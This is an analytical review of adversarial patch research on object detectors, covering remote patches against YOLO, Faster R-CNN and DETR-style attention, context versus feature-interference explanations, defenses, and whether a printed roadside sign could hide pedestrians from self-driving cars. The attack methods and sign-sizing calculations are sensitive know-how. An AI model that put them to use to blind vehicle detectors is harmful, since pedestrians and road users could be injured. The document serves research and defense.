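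To get from features back to pixels, the derivation multiplies by each pixel's influence on the features. This influence comes from the convolutional layers below the block and follows the usual Gaussian pattern, so a pixel in the patch mainly affects the features at its own location. The block then passes the change to every other position. A patch near the object also affects the detection through the ordinary convolutions, which explains the higher success rates in the middle of the map.

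The formula may also explain why a patch computed for one position works in others. The sum over j includes all positions equally, so moving the patch changes where its term appears in the sum but hardly changes the total. Huang and colleagues suggest that the results are weaker at the edges because a patch at the border of the image affects fewer positions in the feature map, but they did not test this.

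The influence of a single distant position may be too small for an attacker to use, even if the derivative is non-zero. Suppose the feature map has 2,400 positions, all the features equal 1 and W_g is 1. The derivative of y_i is then about 1 with respect to the feature at its own position, but only 2/2,400, or about 0.0008, with respect to any other feature.

The attack is plausible because a patch can produce unusually strong features. In the same example, y_i starts at 1. If a patch occupies 24 of the 2,400 positions (1%) and raises their features from 1 to 10, each contributes 100 to the sum instead of 1. Together they contribute 2,400, slightly more than the 2,376 from all the other positions. The sum therefore rises from 2,400 to 4,776, and y_i almost doubles at every position outside the patch.

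The derivation also has a gap. Huang and colleagues state that the derivative is non-zero everywhere because the features are not all zero. But the product 2x_i x_m is zero whenever either feature is zero, even if all the others are large. Many networks set negative features to zero, so a distant pixel can have no influence through a particular channel. A real layer has hundreds of channels, so the pixel is unlikely to have no influence through any of them, but the one-channel calculation cannot prove this.

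The simplified block also differs from the one in the experiments, which uses an exponential of the match instead of a plain product. The derivation is therefore a reason to expect long-range influence, but the evidence that an attacker can exploit it comes from the experiments.

### Why the ordinary detector resisted

The ordinary Faster R-CNN missed a stop sign in only 7.6% of frames. But DPatch nearly eliminated Faster R-CNN's mAP, and Lee and Kolter's patch removed most of YOLOv3's, although neither detector had a non-local block. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

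DPatch most likely affected distant detections because its pixel values were invalid. Values far beyond white can make up for the weak connection between a box and distant pixels, and DPatch lost most of its effect on YOLOv3 when Lee and Kolter clipped it to the valid range. Huang and colleagues used printable patches, so this explanation doesn't apply to their results.

Pixel values do not explain the results for YOLO, because Saha et al. and Lee and Kolter also obtained large effects with valid patches. The size of the patch matters more. Saha et al.'s corner patch covered 5.8% of the image. In the stop-sign test, a sign 100 pixels wide received a patch 150 pixels wide, which covers only 1.1% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame. For the patch to cover 5.8% of that frame, the sign would have to be about 230 pixels wide, and many signs were much smaller.

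When Saha and colleagues reduced their universal patch to 1.4% of the image, it lowered YOLOv2's mean AP by only 0.4 points. At a similar patch size, YOLOv2 therefore resisted the attack about as well as the ordinary Faster R-CNN, which removes much of the apparent conflict.

Resolution may add to the difference. YOLO shrank each input image to 416 pixels wide, so an object halfway across was only about 200 pixels from the edge. Faster R-CNN usually works on larger images. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, the same object would be 500 pixels from the edge, and if influence fades with distance in pixels, less of it would reach the object.

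The attacks also had different goals. Lee and Kolter raised the detector's total loss and measured success by mAP. Some of their patches covered objects. Huang and colleagues lowered the probability of one category and counted only signs that disappeared. Against the ordinary detector, their boat patches caused false detections only on or around the patch, and such detections can lower mAP without hiding any object.

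Stop signs may also be hard to hide. The universal patches of Saha and colleagues hardly affected the most resistant categories, and the 7.6% success rate for stop signs seems similarly low, though it was measured differently.

Ordinary Faster R-CNN may still be vulnerable to remote patches, even though one attack failed. When a patch has little influence on a detection, the gradient used to optimize the patch is also weak, so a longer or better-designed search might find a stronger one. The faint rectangles of Li and colleagues did disturb Faster R-CNN, although probably from close to the objects. Settling the question would require attacking one detector with valid patches of several sizes at several distances.

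### Detectors built on attention

Non-local blocks are an optional addition to a convolutional detector, but detection transformers include the same kind of calculation as standard. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes the original model, DETR, as the first of a family that now leads the main detection benchmarks. In DETR, a convolutional backbone turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, called tokens. An encoder then lets the tokens exchange information through attention, and a decoder uses the result to output a fixed number of candidate objects, each with a category or the label "background".

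In DETR's attention layers, each token produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens by a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the sum of all the values, multiplied by their weights:

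$$\text{weight}_{im} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here q_i is the query of token i, k_m is the key of token m, and d is their dimension. Apart from the scaling by √d, this matches the exponential form of the non-local block that Huang and colleagues tested.

Because of the exponential, one token can receive most of the weight. Suppose an image has 625 tokens and all the scores for a query are 0, so each token has a weight of 1/625. If a patch raises the score of one token to 8, that token's weight becomes 2,981/(2,981 + 624), or about 83%. The other 624 tokens, including those on the object, share the remaining 17%.

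Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues built an attack on this weakness in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022). They observe that the queries and keys in a trained transformer tend to form two separate clusters, far apart. Moving a single key towards the query cluster therefore raises its score with nearly all the queries at once. These distances are between vectors and have little to do with how far apart two tokens are in the picture.

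An attacker who only tries to make the detector's output wrong may fail to exploit the attention weights. When the softmax already gives most of the weight to a few tokens, a small change to the scores hardly alters the weights, so the gradient through the weights is weak. Lovisotto and colleagues found it roughly 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values in most of the layers they examined. They therefore added a second goal to the attack that rewards a high score between the patch's key and all the queries before the softmax.

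They tested the attack on 100 COCO photographs, resized so that the shorter side measured 800 pixels. The patch had valid pixel values and was centred 80 pixels from the top and left edges. The largest version, 64 by 64 pixels, covered less than 0.64% of the image, about a ninth of the share covered in the corner test on YOLOv2. They computed a new patch for each photograph, using 1,000 updates to make the detector label everything as background. Before scoring, they removed detections and objects that lay mostly under the patch.

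The table gives mAP for four versions of DETR, which differ in the depth of the backbone and the fineness of the token grid.

| Version of DETR | No patch | Patch aimed at the output | Patch aimed at output and attention | The same patch, one token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 51.85 |
| 50 layers, finer grid | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 52.92 |
| 101 layers | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 48.85 |
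| 101 layers, finer grid | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 56.61 |

For the version with 101 layers, mAP fell from 54.41 to 2.07, which Lovisotto and colleagues interpret as the loss of the vast majority of objects. A patch that targeted only the attention in the encoder's first layer, with no goal for the output, was equally effective, reducing mAP to 2.05.

The last column comes from a test of the mechanism, in which Lovisotto and colleagues left the patch in the image but replaced the one token they had targeted with the token computed from the clean image. This restored nearly all the lost mAP, although the other tokens around the patch remained disturbed. The loss therefore can't be explained by the patch merely covering objects or making the scene look strange, since it still did both after the token was replaced.

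Restoring the token made little difference when the patch had been aimed only at the output. For the 101-layer version, mAP rose only from 31.76 to 33.35. Those patches must have acted through several tokens at once, so a small remote patch can disturb DETR in more than one way.

The attack had favourable conditions: full access to the model, a patch tailored to each photograph and an exact position chosen to line up with the targeted token. Lovisotto and colleagues did not compute a universal patch for DETR or test whether the patch still works when shifted by a few pixels. Their results show that a small corner patch can suppress detections across an image, but they do not show that someone could do this with a poster.

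Tests on image classifiers compared a patch in the corner of the image with one in the centre. Moving the patch from the corner to the centre reduced the accuracy under attack of ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, from 49.0% to 31.1%. The accuracy of two transformers barely changed, going from 0.1% to 0.2% for one and from 13.1% to 11.7% for the other. A central patch may cover part of the object, since objects in these photographs are often central, but that would be true for all three models, and only ResNet50 was much more vulnerable to a central patch.

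These results seem to conflict with *DisPatch* (2025), which reports that DETR withstood three patch attacks better than YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN did. Both findings can hold, because the weaker results for patches aimed only at the output suggest that DETR can look robust when an attack does not target attention. How detectors rank under general-purpose attacks is therefore a poor guide to how they would fare against an attacker who knows their design.

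### Attention to a few points

Many newer detection transformers use deformable attention, in which each query reads from only a few points instead of from every token. *Attention Deficit is Ordered!* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) gives four points as an example. The network uses the query's features to predict each point's weight and its offset from a reference position. Using only a few points greatly reduces the computation needed for large images.

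The attack that works on DETR fails on Deformable DETR, where no single token is visible to all the queries. Drawing attention to one key therefore does not redirect all the queries. When Alam and colleagues tried such an attack, average precision hardly fell, even with their larger patches.

They then attacked the offsets instead. In their most elaborate version, one patch shifts the points that the queries read towards a second patch, which contains a pattern that disrupts detection. The first patch is optimized to minimize the squared distance between those points and the second patch's location. In a simpler version, a single patch does both. They computed the patches on 360 COCO images and tested them on 40 others. Patches of at most 48 by 48 pixels, less than 0.4% of a 768 by 768 image, reduced average precision to 0%.

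Distance appears to matter more here than in DETR. Adding more target patches strengthened the attack, which Alam and colleagues attribute to the shorter distance from each pixel to the nearest patch. Spreading the patches evenly also worked better than placing them at random. This makes sense if redirecting a point farther requires a larger change to the features. Jayasundara and colleagues likewise describe the first patch as redirecting the tokens near it.

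The fall to 0% is weaker evidence of remote suppression than the DETR results. Alam and colleagues did not keep the patches away from objects, and they increased the model's total loss, so false alarms may account for part of the drop. Their equations also add a perturbation of unlimited size to the image without clipping the result to valid pixel values, the same problem that inflated DPatch's results.

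In another experiment, they attacked a system that combines seven cameras to locate people on a shared ground plan. The attack still worked when the patches appeared in only some of the cameras, because the system can use points from all the other cameras' images when it processes a position in one image. It also worked when the redirecting patches and the disruptive patches were in different cameras. A pattern in one camera's view can therefore interfere with the evidence from another camera, although the system reports one combined result rather than a separate detection for each camera.

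Jayasundara and colleagues show how much detection transformers depend on attention by corrupting it with faint changes to the whole image. Their attack pushes the attention of tokens on objects towards a wrong pattern, without using the detector's output. One pattern spreads attention evenly over all positions, so every object receives the same average of the whole scene. Another reverses the ranking of positions, so the most relevant get the least attention. All four patterns tested reduced the mAP of a 50-layer DETR from 42.1 on clean images to below 3. The attack also reduced the mAP of DINO, a detector with deformable attention, from 56.8 to 1.44.

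Because this attack changes the whole image, including the objects, it does not show how far away a change can be and still affect a detection. It does show that deformable attention is not a general protection. It is an open question whether a remote patch could exploit the same weakness in RT-DETR or in the recent YOLO versions that include attention. The answer may depend on whether each position in those detectors can use information from the whole image or only part of it, and on how much of the final score comes from ordinary convolutions.

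## Whether the effect shows that detectors rely on context

Saha and colleagues believe that their corner patch works because YOLOv2 takes account of the surrounding objects and the scene as well as the object itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. The patch covers no object of the attacked category.
2. The detector loses many of those objects when the patch is present, but not when a plain square takes its place.
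3. The detector's output for those objects therefore depends on pixels outside their boxes.
4. The detector therefore reasons from context, and the attack exploits that reasoning.

Saha and colleagues' choice of photographs, their white-square control and their test with 1×1 filters support the first three steps. The fourth step does not follow from the third, because "context" can mean two things.

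Context in the weak sense is anything outside the box that changes the output, while in the strong sense it is information about an object that the detector has learned to draw from the scene. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes such links between objects by which objects appear together, their relative positions and their relative sizes. A detector that had learned these links would give a computer mouse a higher score when a keyboard is beside it.

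A system can depend on its surroundings without using them as information. An electric drill next door may make a radio crackle, but the radio does not use the drill to decode the broadcast. A patch could disturb a detector in a similar way.

Nakka and Salzmann (2019) use the word in both senses in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. They attacked networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using images of 1,024 by 512 pixels. They tried to get moving objects such as cars labelled as the nearest background by making faint changes only to static regions, such as roads and buildings, and they kept those changes a minimum distance from every moving object. The table gives the share of targeted pixels that took the false label. Accuracy is the mean IoU between predicted and true regions on clean images.

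| Network | Accuracy | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 0.64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 0.67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN is a plain convolutional network. The other four have extra layers that gather information from a wider area. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that using context makes networks more accurate but also lets an attack affect distant regions, so more accurate networks are easier to attack.

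PSPNet and PSANet fit that conclusion, but DANet and DRN do not. DANet is barely more accurate than FCN, and DRN is slightly less accurate, yet both are far more vulnerable at 50 pixels. Among these five networks, those with a path for distant information are more vulnerable, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

### What context adds to accuracy

If detectors relied heavily on context in the strong sense, more context should noticeably improve them. Researchers have long found this hard to measure. Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues complained in *An Empirical Study of Context in Object Detection* that most earlier experiments used home-made datasets and unusual baselines, which made it hard to isolate the contribution of context.

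Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017), in *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, compared the results of 12 papers that had added context to an existing detector. On Pascal VOC, most methods gained less than 2 points of AP for most categories, and some categories got worse. Most methods did make substantial gains on bottles, horses, aeroplanes, trains and cats. Barnea and Ben-Shahar found that the gains were generally small partly because relations between objects usually cannot distinguish a well-placed box from a badly placed one, although they can help show when a detector has mistaken background for an object or one category for another.

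The universal corner patch lowered YOLOv2's score by about 20 points. If context normally contributes only a point or two, losing that contribution could not account for a drop this large.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the surveyed gains are improvements over detectors that may already have used some context internally. Second, Barnea and Ben-Shahar note that nobody fully understood how far convolutional detectors do this, and *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) still calls for research into how context affects a model.

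Context and appearance also usually agree in ordinary photographs. When an aeroplane is in the sky, its shape and the sky are both evidence for an aeroplane, so ignoring the sky changes few decisions, even if the detector gives it a lot of weight. A patch could make context and appearance disagree by producing overwhelming evidence for an indoor scene, which might outweigh the aeroplane's shape. The context account is most plausible if the patch acts as an exaggerated false cue of this kind.

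### Abnormally strong features

According to the rival account, the patch produces unusually strong features that spread through the layers all boxes share and overwhelm the features of real objects. This explanation does not require any learned links.

Most of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, pasted universal patches covering 5% of the image at random positions and examined the features inside ResNet-50. They measured the norm of each feature vector, which is its length, and computed the ratio

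$$R = \frac{\max_{i,j}\lVert f^{*}_{i,j}\rVert}{\mathrm{mean}_{i,j}\lVert \tilde f_{i,j}\rVert}$$

Here f̃ is the feature vector at position (i, j) in the clean image, and f* is the change that the patch causes there. R measures the largest change relative to the typical strength of the clean features. It averaged 1.05 in an early layer, 1.80 and 2.98 in later ones, and 3.39 in the last. The largest changes were at the patch's position.

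Yu and colleagues attribute this to the way such classifiers average features over all positions to reach a decision. Suppose there are 49 positions, and each contributes 1 to the score for "dog" and nothing to "toaster". A patch that affects only seven of them has to add more than 7 to the toaster score at each one for "toaster" to score higher. A small patch can therefore outweigh the rest of the image only by producing strong features. When Yu and colleagues limited the feature norms, accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to almost 60%, even though they recomputed the patch against the modified network. This is good evidence that strong features cause the misclassification.

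Other work on classifiers also links adversarial patches to abnormal activations. *LanCe* (2019) describes the patches as meaningless patterns that cause such activations. *PatchGuard* (2020) states that an attacker facing a network with small receptive fields must create a small region of abnormally high feature values.

The explanation doesn't transfer directly to detectors, because they score each box separately. To hide a pedestrian, the patch has to change the features at the pedestrian's position. Being conspicuous is not enough, as the toaster sticker's failure against Faster R-CNN showed.

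Yu and colleagues' measurements also show that strong features spread only a limited distance. In ResNet-50, the patch's effect fell off with distance roughly as a Gaussian curve does, and most feature vectors hardly changed. Strong features can still compensate for a weak connection. If only 2% of a change in the corner reaches the pedestrian's position, a change of normal size has little effect there, but one ten times as large alters the features by 20% of their normal strength. The account fits detectors with non-local blocks or attention better, because those layers sum over all positions, much as a classifier's average does.

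*Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) gives the rival account some further support. It describes a patch computed only to disturb the features that a network's encoder extracts from pixels, without any information about the task. The patch fooled networks for several tasks about as well as patches computed with that information, so an attacker can evidently do much of the damage without targeting any particular link between objects and scenes.

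The accounts differ on whether the damage depends on associations that the detector learned from its training images. Finding strong features in a detector would not by itself refute the context account, because an exaggerated cue for an indoor scene would also be a strong feature.

### Training on objects in the wrong scene

Saha and colleagues tried to weaken those associations. They took two random photographs from the Pascal VOC training set, cut an object out of one and pasted it at the same location in the other, so a sheep might appear in a kitchen. They blurred the edges of the pasted object and deleted the labels of any objects it hid. Then they trained YOLOv2 on these images and computed new universal corner patches against it.

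They also trained a detector with a penalty on outside influence, which they call Grad-defense. It uses the derivative of a detection's confidence y with respect to each feature A in layer 16 of the network:

$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right| \qquad \hat\beta_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}} \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$$

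The sum over k adds up the channels at one position, and the division makes the values for all positions sum to 1. B is the detected box, so the last sum is the share of the influence that comes from inside it. If 30% comes from outside, the penalty term is −0.7. Training lowers this term towards −1, where all the influence comes from inside the box. A third version penalised derivatives with respect to pixels instead of features.

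| Training | Clean images | With universal patch | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Out-of-context objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| Penalty on feature derivatives | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Penalty on pixel derivatives | 65.80 | 48.97 | 16.8 |

Out-of-context training reduced the damage by about three quarters, but this supports the context account less strongly than it seems to, because much of the reduction comes from lower accuracy on clean images. That accuracy fell by 11.2 points, while accuracy under attack rose by only 4.1. In nine of the 20 categories, including people, dogs and chairs, AP under attack was lower than with normal training.

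The lower starting point explains only part of this result. The detector with the pixel penalty was just as inaccurate on clean images but still lost 16.8 points to the patch, so out-of-context training did provide some protection. The protection was clearest for aeroplanes, for which the normal detector lost about 50 points of AP and the retrained one only 9 (from 79.93% to 70.81%).

Both accounts can explain this protection. The pasted objects broke up the usual combinations of objects and scenes, which should help if the patch exploits those combinations. They also gave the detector thousands of examples of finding the original objects despite a pasted object elsewhere in the picture, and a detector trained that way could learn to withstand interference of any kind. Saha and colleagues did not train a comparison detector on objects pasted into suitable scenes, which would have provided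 the same practice while keeping the usual combinations.

### Penalising influence from outside the box

The feature penalty reduced the damage by 45% and lowered the score on clean images by less than one point. It also reduced the damage from patches computed separately for each photograph, which lowered mean AP by 14.5 points with the penalty and 20.6 without it.

This result confirms that the attack works through influence from outside the box, but it does not show whether that influence is learned information or interference, since weakening the connection to the corner should reduce the damage in either case. The small loss of accuracy on clean images is more informative. If YOLOv2 had depended on distant scenery to recognise objects, training it to ignore that scenery should have made it noticeably worse on those images.

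The detector may still have used context that the penalty missed. A layer-16 feature inside an aeroplane's box can contain information from up to 90 pixels away, and the penalty counts all of it as coming from inside the box. This may also be why the attack still partly worked, since the patch is 100 pixels wide and some objects lie close to it.

Another possible reason is that Saha and colleagues calculated the derivatives on ordinary images during training. A detector can be insensitive to small changes in the corner but still react to a large one. If this is the reason, an attacker can exploit a path that the detector hardly uses in normal operation, which favours the rival account.

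### Maps of the features behind a detection

To see which parts of an image a detection draws on, Saha and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map for a classifier's decision. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives for each channel over the whole image, so it loses track of where they came from. In an example with three boats, the map for the right-most boat highlighted all of them. The adapted method, DetGrad-CAM, keeps the positions separate:

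$$\tilde G_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the example images, the maps for the normal detector extend further beyond the object than those for the detector with the feature penalty. Saha and colleagues take this to mean that the penalised detector uses less context.

The maps are weak evidence about the attack. They cover a few examples with no measurement over the test set, and the penalised detector had been trained to reduce very similar derivatives. The formula also sets negative totals to zero, so the maps leave out influence that lowers a detection's score, which is how a patch that hides an object must work. For example, a feature with a strength of 2 and a derivative of −0.1 contributes −0.2, but if the total at its position is negative, the map is blank there.

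### Natural patches and vulnerable categories

The "out-of-context" patch that Saha and colleagues used as a control hardly changed mean AP, and no category's AP fell by more than 1.6 points. If YOLOv2 failed to detect objects whenever their surroundings seemed wrong, this patch should have made it miss some of them.

The control rules out only a simple version of the context account. An aeroplane with a foreign object in one corner of the image is still surrounded by sky, so most of its usual context remains. A computed pattern might also be a much stronger cue than any natural picture. But this second defence makes the context account harder to test, because the damage would then come from cues that never occur in real scenes.

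If this account is right, the categories that depend most on context should be the most vulnerable to the patch. Barnea and Ben-Shahar found substantial gains from context for five categories. Three of these, aeroplanes, trains and cats, are among the four categories that lost most to the universal patch. The other two, horses (13.5 points) and bottles (5.0), lost less than average.

Another rough measure of each category's dependence on context is how much AP it lost on clean images after the detector trained on out-of-context scenes.

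| Category | Clean AP lost through out-of-context training | AP lost to the patch, normal detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 20.4 | 6.6 |
| Potted plant | 17.9 | 10.7 |
| Bird | 17.7 | 37.5 |
| Bottle | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Train | 10.8 | 45.5 |
| Bus | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| Aeroplane | −0.7 | 49.6 |

Detection of chairs suffered most from the change in training but was among the least affected by the patch. The reverse was true of aeroplanes. Across all 20 categories, the correlation between the two columns is close to zero (about −0.1). The first column doesn't measure context alone, because pasted objects also make training images less realistic. Even so, the context account predicts a positive correlation, which the results don't show.

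### Ordinary objects that change distant detections

Distant effects also occur without an attacker. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them into others without any optimisation, in *The Elephant in the Room*. In their main example, they moved an elephant around a living room and ran Faster R-CNN on each version. At some positions the detector stopped detecting a cup or a book that the elephant did not touch, and at one it relabelled a chair as a couch.

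To measure how common this is, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. They matched the boxes found before and after, and calculated

$$S = \frac{\sum w}{\max(|D'|-1,\; |D|)}$$

where w is the overlap between two matched boxes of the same category, D is the set of original detections and D′ is the set found with the pasted object in place. Subtracting 1 allows for the detection of the pasted object itself. If the detector originally found four objects and now misses one, with the other boxes unchanged, S is 3/4.

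S fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions. When Rosenfeld and colleagues kept only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original boxes, the figure was 4.5%. This is not a rate of suppression, because a threshold of 0.5 misses many cases in which one object among several disappears, and extra false detections also lower S. With a stricter threshold of 0.95, the figure rose to 9%, but that includes cases where boxes only shifted slightly.

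These results are compatible with the failure of Saha and colleagues' natural patch. Rosenfeld and colleagues placed the foreign object all over the image, often close to other objects, and large changes were still uncommon. Mean AP can also stay the same when a foreign object makes some objects harder to detect and others easier.

Rosenfeld and colleagues consider several causes. Unusual combinations such as elephants and books could mislead a detector that has learned which objects normally occur together. The pasted object could also start a chain reaction in non-maximum suppression by covering another object, whose box then no longer suppresses a neighbouring box. That chain begins with a covered object, so it cannot easily explain the 4.5%.

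They favour an explanation they call feature interference, in which features from elsewhere get mixed into an object's score, and they consider the effects of context a special case of it. Their example is a partly visible cat that YOLOv3 labelled "zebra". The label stayed the same when they blanked everything outside its bounding box, but changed to "cat" when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label changed to "dog".

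Random noise contains no objects or scenes, so a learned association between dogs and their surroundings is unlikely to explain the last change. This is the most direct evidence that distant pixels can interfere with a detection without serving as context in the strong sense. But it comes from a single image, and the noise filled the entire area outside the box, including the pixels next to its edge.

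Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to new positions within the same photograph, which avoids unusual combinations of categories. The detections still changed, but the paper shows only four examples, and some copies partly covered other objects.

### An experiment to separate the two accounts

A first test would take little work because the patches already exist. Saha and colleagues scored each universal patch only on its own category. Scoring every patch on all 20 categories would show which other objects it makes easier or harder to detect. If the effect comes from the detector's reliance on context, a patch that hides aeroplanes should also weaken detection of other things found in the sky, and might improve detection of things found indoors. If the patch only causes interference, its effects on other categories need not match which objects appear together in the training photographs.

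A stronger test would compare two detectors with the same architecture, trained on the same cut-out objects and empty backgrounds. One would train on images with each object pasted into a scene where it normally occurs, at a plausible position and size. The other would train on images with objects assigned to scenes at random, so that the scene carries no information about the object's category. Both training sets would contain the same artificial edges and the same number of pasted objects, which would remove the main ambiguity in the out-of-context training.

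She would then compute universal patches against each detector with equal effort, place them several object heights from the targets, and compare the lost detections with those caused by a plain patch. If the patches hide 40% of objects from the first detector and almost none from the second, they work through learned links. If they hide about 40% from both, the links are unnecessary. If they hide 40% from the first and 30% from the second, about three quarters of the effect does not need the links.

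Training on random scenes might teach the second detector to ignore everything outside the box, which would also protect it against interference. To check for this, the experimenter could skip the patch and insert equally strong random features directly at its position in both networks. If distant scores change by the same amount in both, the detectors are equally susceptible to interference, and any remaining difference between the patches' effects must come from what the first detector learned about scenes.

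## What an attacker gains by not touching the object, and what it costs

Lee and Kolter suggested that an attacker could use their patch to hide every pedestrian, car and street sign from a self-driving car "just by placing a well-crafted sign on the sidewalk". Pavlitskaya and colleagues, who also use self-driving as their example, consider patches that don't need to touch the object more realistic and more dangerous.

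A patch worn on the body suits people who want to evade a camera, but an attacker who wants a car to hit a stranger would need the stranger to wear it. A sign on the pavement displaying the patch requires neither the pedestrian's consent nor any contact with her, and the attacker can put it up the night before. One sign could also hide everyone at a crossing, including people who arrive later, whereas each person would need their own worn patch. Avoiding contact is less of an advantage when the target is a traffic sign, because anybody can walk up to one and put a sticker on it.

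The sidewalk attack can succeed only if the sign appears large enough in the camera image, and its pattern survives printing and works on the car's detector. The sign also has to keep people undetected long enough to change how the car drives.

### How large the sign would have to be

The patches that hid distant objects from YOLO in digital tests were about 100 pixels wide in an image of 416 pixels. The real width of such a patch depends on its distance from the camera. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, use the standard pinhole model of a camera:

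$$\frac{L}{D} = \frac{s}{f}$$

Here L is an object's real size, D is its distance, s is its size in the image and f is the focal length. For an image w pixels wide with a field of view of angle θ, the focal length in pixels is w / (2 tan(θ/2)). The real width is therefore

$$L = \frac{s}{w}\cdot 2D\tan\frac{\theta}{2}$$

With a field of view of 60 degrees, a patch 10 metres away has to be

$$\frac{100}{416}\times 2\times 10\times\tan 30^\circ \approx 2.8 \text{ metres}$$

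wide, and one 20 metres away has to be 5.6 metres wide. The patch is square, so it is equally tall. In the same image, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 10 metres away is only about 61 pixels tall.

The calculation assumes that the sign faces the camera, that the lens does not distort the picture, and that the detector receives the full width of the view scaled down to 416 pixels. The 60-degree angle is only an example. At 10 metres, the patch would need to be 1.3 metres wide for a 30-degree lens and 8.3 metres wide for a 120-degree lens.

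A sign of ordinary size, 1 metre wide, reaches 100 pixels only when the car is 3.6 metres away, a distance the car covers in a third of a second at 25 miles per hour. At that range the camera's view extends only 2.1 metres to either side of its centre line, so a sign on the pavement would probably already be out of view. Pavlitskaya and colleagues similarly note that patches that look large in the image must be either close to the camera or so big that printing and carrying them is impractical.

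Attention-based detectors might be vulnerable to smaller signs. The corner patches that defeated DETR took up at most 8% of the image's width, or about 0.9 metres at a distance of 10 metres. But Lovisotto and colleagues tailored each patch to one photograph, which an attacker cannot do for a passing car.

### What happens when the patch is printed

Lee and Kolter printed their patch on ordinary paper and ran YOLOv3 on a live webcam feed. The patch hid objects it did not overlap, but it had less influence on those farther away. At the sides of the picture, it had to be larger to hide distant objects, and it failed to hide those the detector was most confident about. It hid moving objects as long as the patch itself was stable.

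These results appear in pictures and a video, without a success rate or a comparison with a plain sheet of paper. The patch's failure to suppress confident detections matters for the sidewalk claim, because a pedestrian close to the car is large and clear in the image, so the detector is likely to detect her with high confidence.

The first patches that Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed failed to hide any objects, as the detector's confidence never fell below the threshold of 0.5. They attribute this to having varied only the patch's position when computing the patches. They then added random changes in hue, brightness, saturation and contrast, rotations of up to 15 degrees, and sizes from 60 to 120 pixels. After these changes, they report an average success rate of 56.1% for random placement and 35.8% for the method that gradually widens the placement area.

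It is unclear how far the 56.1% applies to printed patches. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report it under real-world experiments, but they describe five computations on 10,000 COCO photographs and no camera, scene or number of printed trials. Their success rate also requires matching images with a white patch, which are hard to produce with a camera, so the figure may come largely from pasted patches under simulated changes. If so, the inclusion of smaller patches may explain part of the drop from 73.5% in the earlier digital tests.

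To study why printed patches fail, Schack and colleagues placed one of Lee and Kolter's type in an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The patch hid more objects at 30% of the image's width than at 12%. At every size, a patch pasted digitally into the image worked better than a printed one.

Lighting affected the printed patch much more than digital tests suggested. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and made the room brighter. Once the brightest parts of the image reached pure white, mAP was the same as without a patch, whereas a digitally pasted patch worked at every brightness they tried. They note that overexposure is a common problem for cameras on cars. Under coloured light, the printed patch failed over a range of hues from roughly blue to magenta, while the digital patch did not fail over any such range.

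In one example, mAP was 0.40 with a printed patch under coloured light and 0.14 with a digital imitation of the same light. Part of this difference may come from the imitation, which relied on a small network trained on 23 images. Still, an attacker who tested the patch only on a computer would have expected a much stronger effect than the printed patch produced.

Viewing angle was less of a problem. The printed patch still worked when turned by up to 40 degrees around two of its axes, but stopped working beyond 20 degrees around the third, presumably the camera's line of sight. An upright sign facing the traffic would stay within these limits for most of a car's approach. If it stood 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the angle would reach 40 degrees only at a distance of 3.6 metres.

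Huang and colleagues tested their patch outdoors, using a printed stop sign 19.3 centimetres wide and a patch 28.5 centimetres wide. They filmed the sign with a smartphone at six locations, once without the patch and once with it below or in front of the sign at no fixed distance. According to their table, the detector with the non-local block found 89.9% of the stop signs without the patch and 47.6% with it, but the text of the paper gives 87.2% and 48.0%.

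In a similar test at four locations, another printed patch raised the share of frames with a falsely detected boat from 0.8% to 31.3%. This makes it less likely that the patches worked only by making the scene look odd, since that wouldn't explain why the detector reported boats in particular.

The stop-sign result is the clearest measured success for a printed patch placed off the object, but Huang and colleagues did not film a plain sheet of the same size for comparison or record the gap between patch and sign. Their sign was about a quarter as wide as a full-size one. They left the ordinary Faster R-CNN out of the printed tests because it had already resisted the digital attack, so the result applies only to the detector with the non-local block.

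### Knowing the detector in the car

All these printed patches were white-box attacks, which require access to the detector's internals. Car manufacturers do not publish their detectors, so a real-world attacker would have to design the patch on another model and rely on it transferring.

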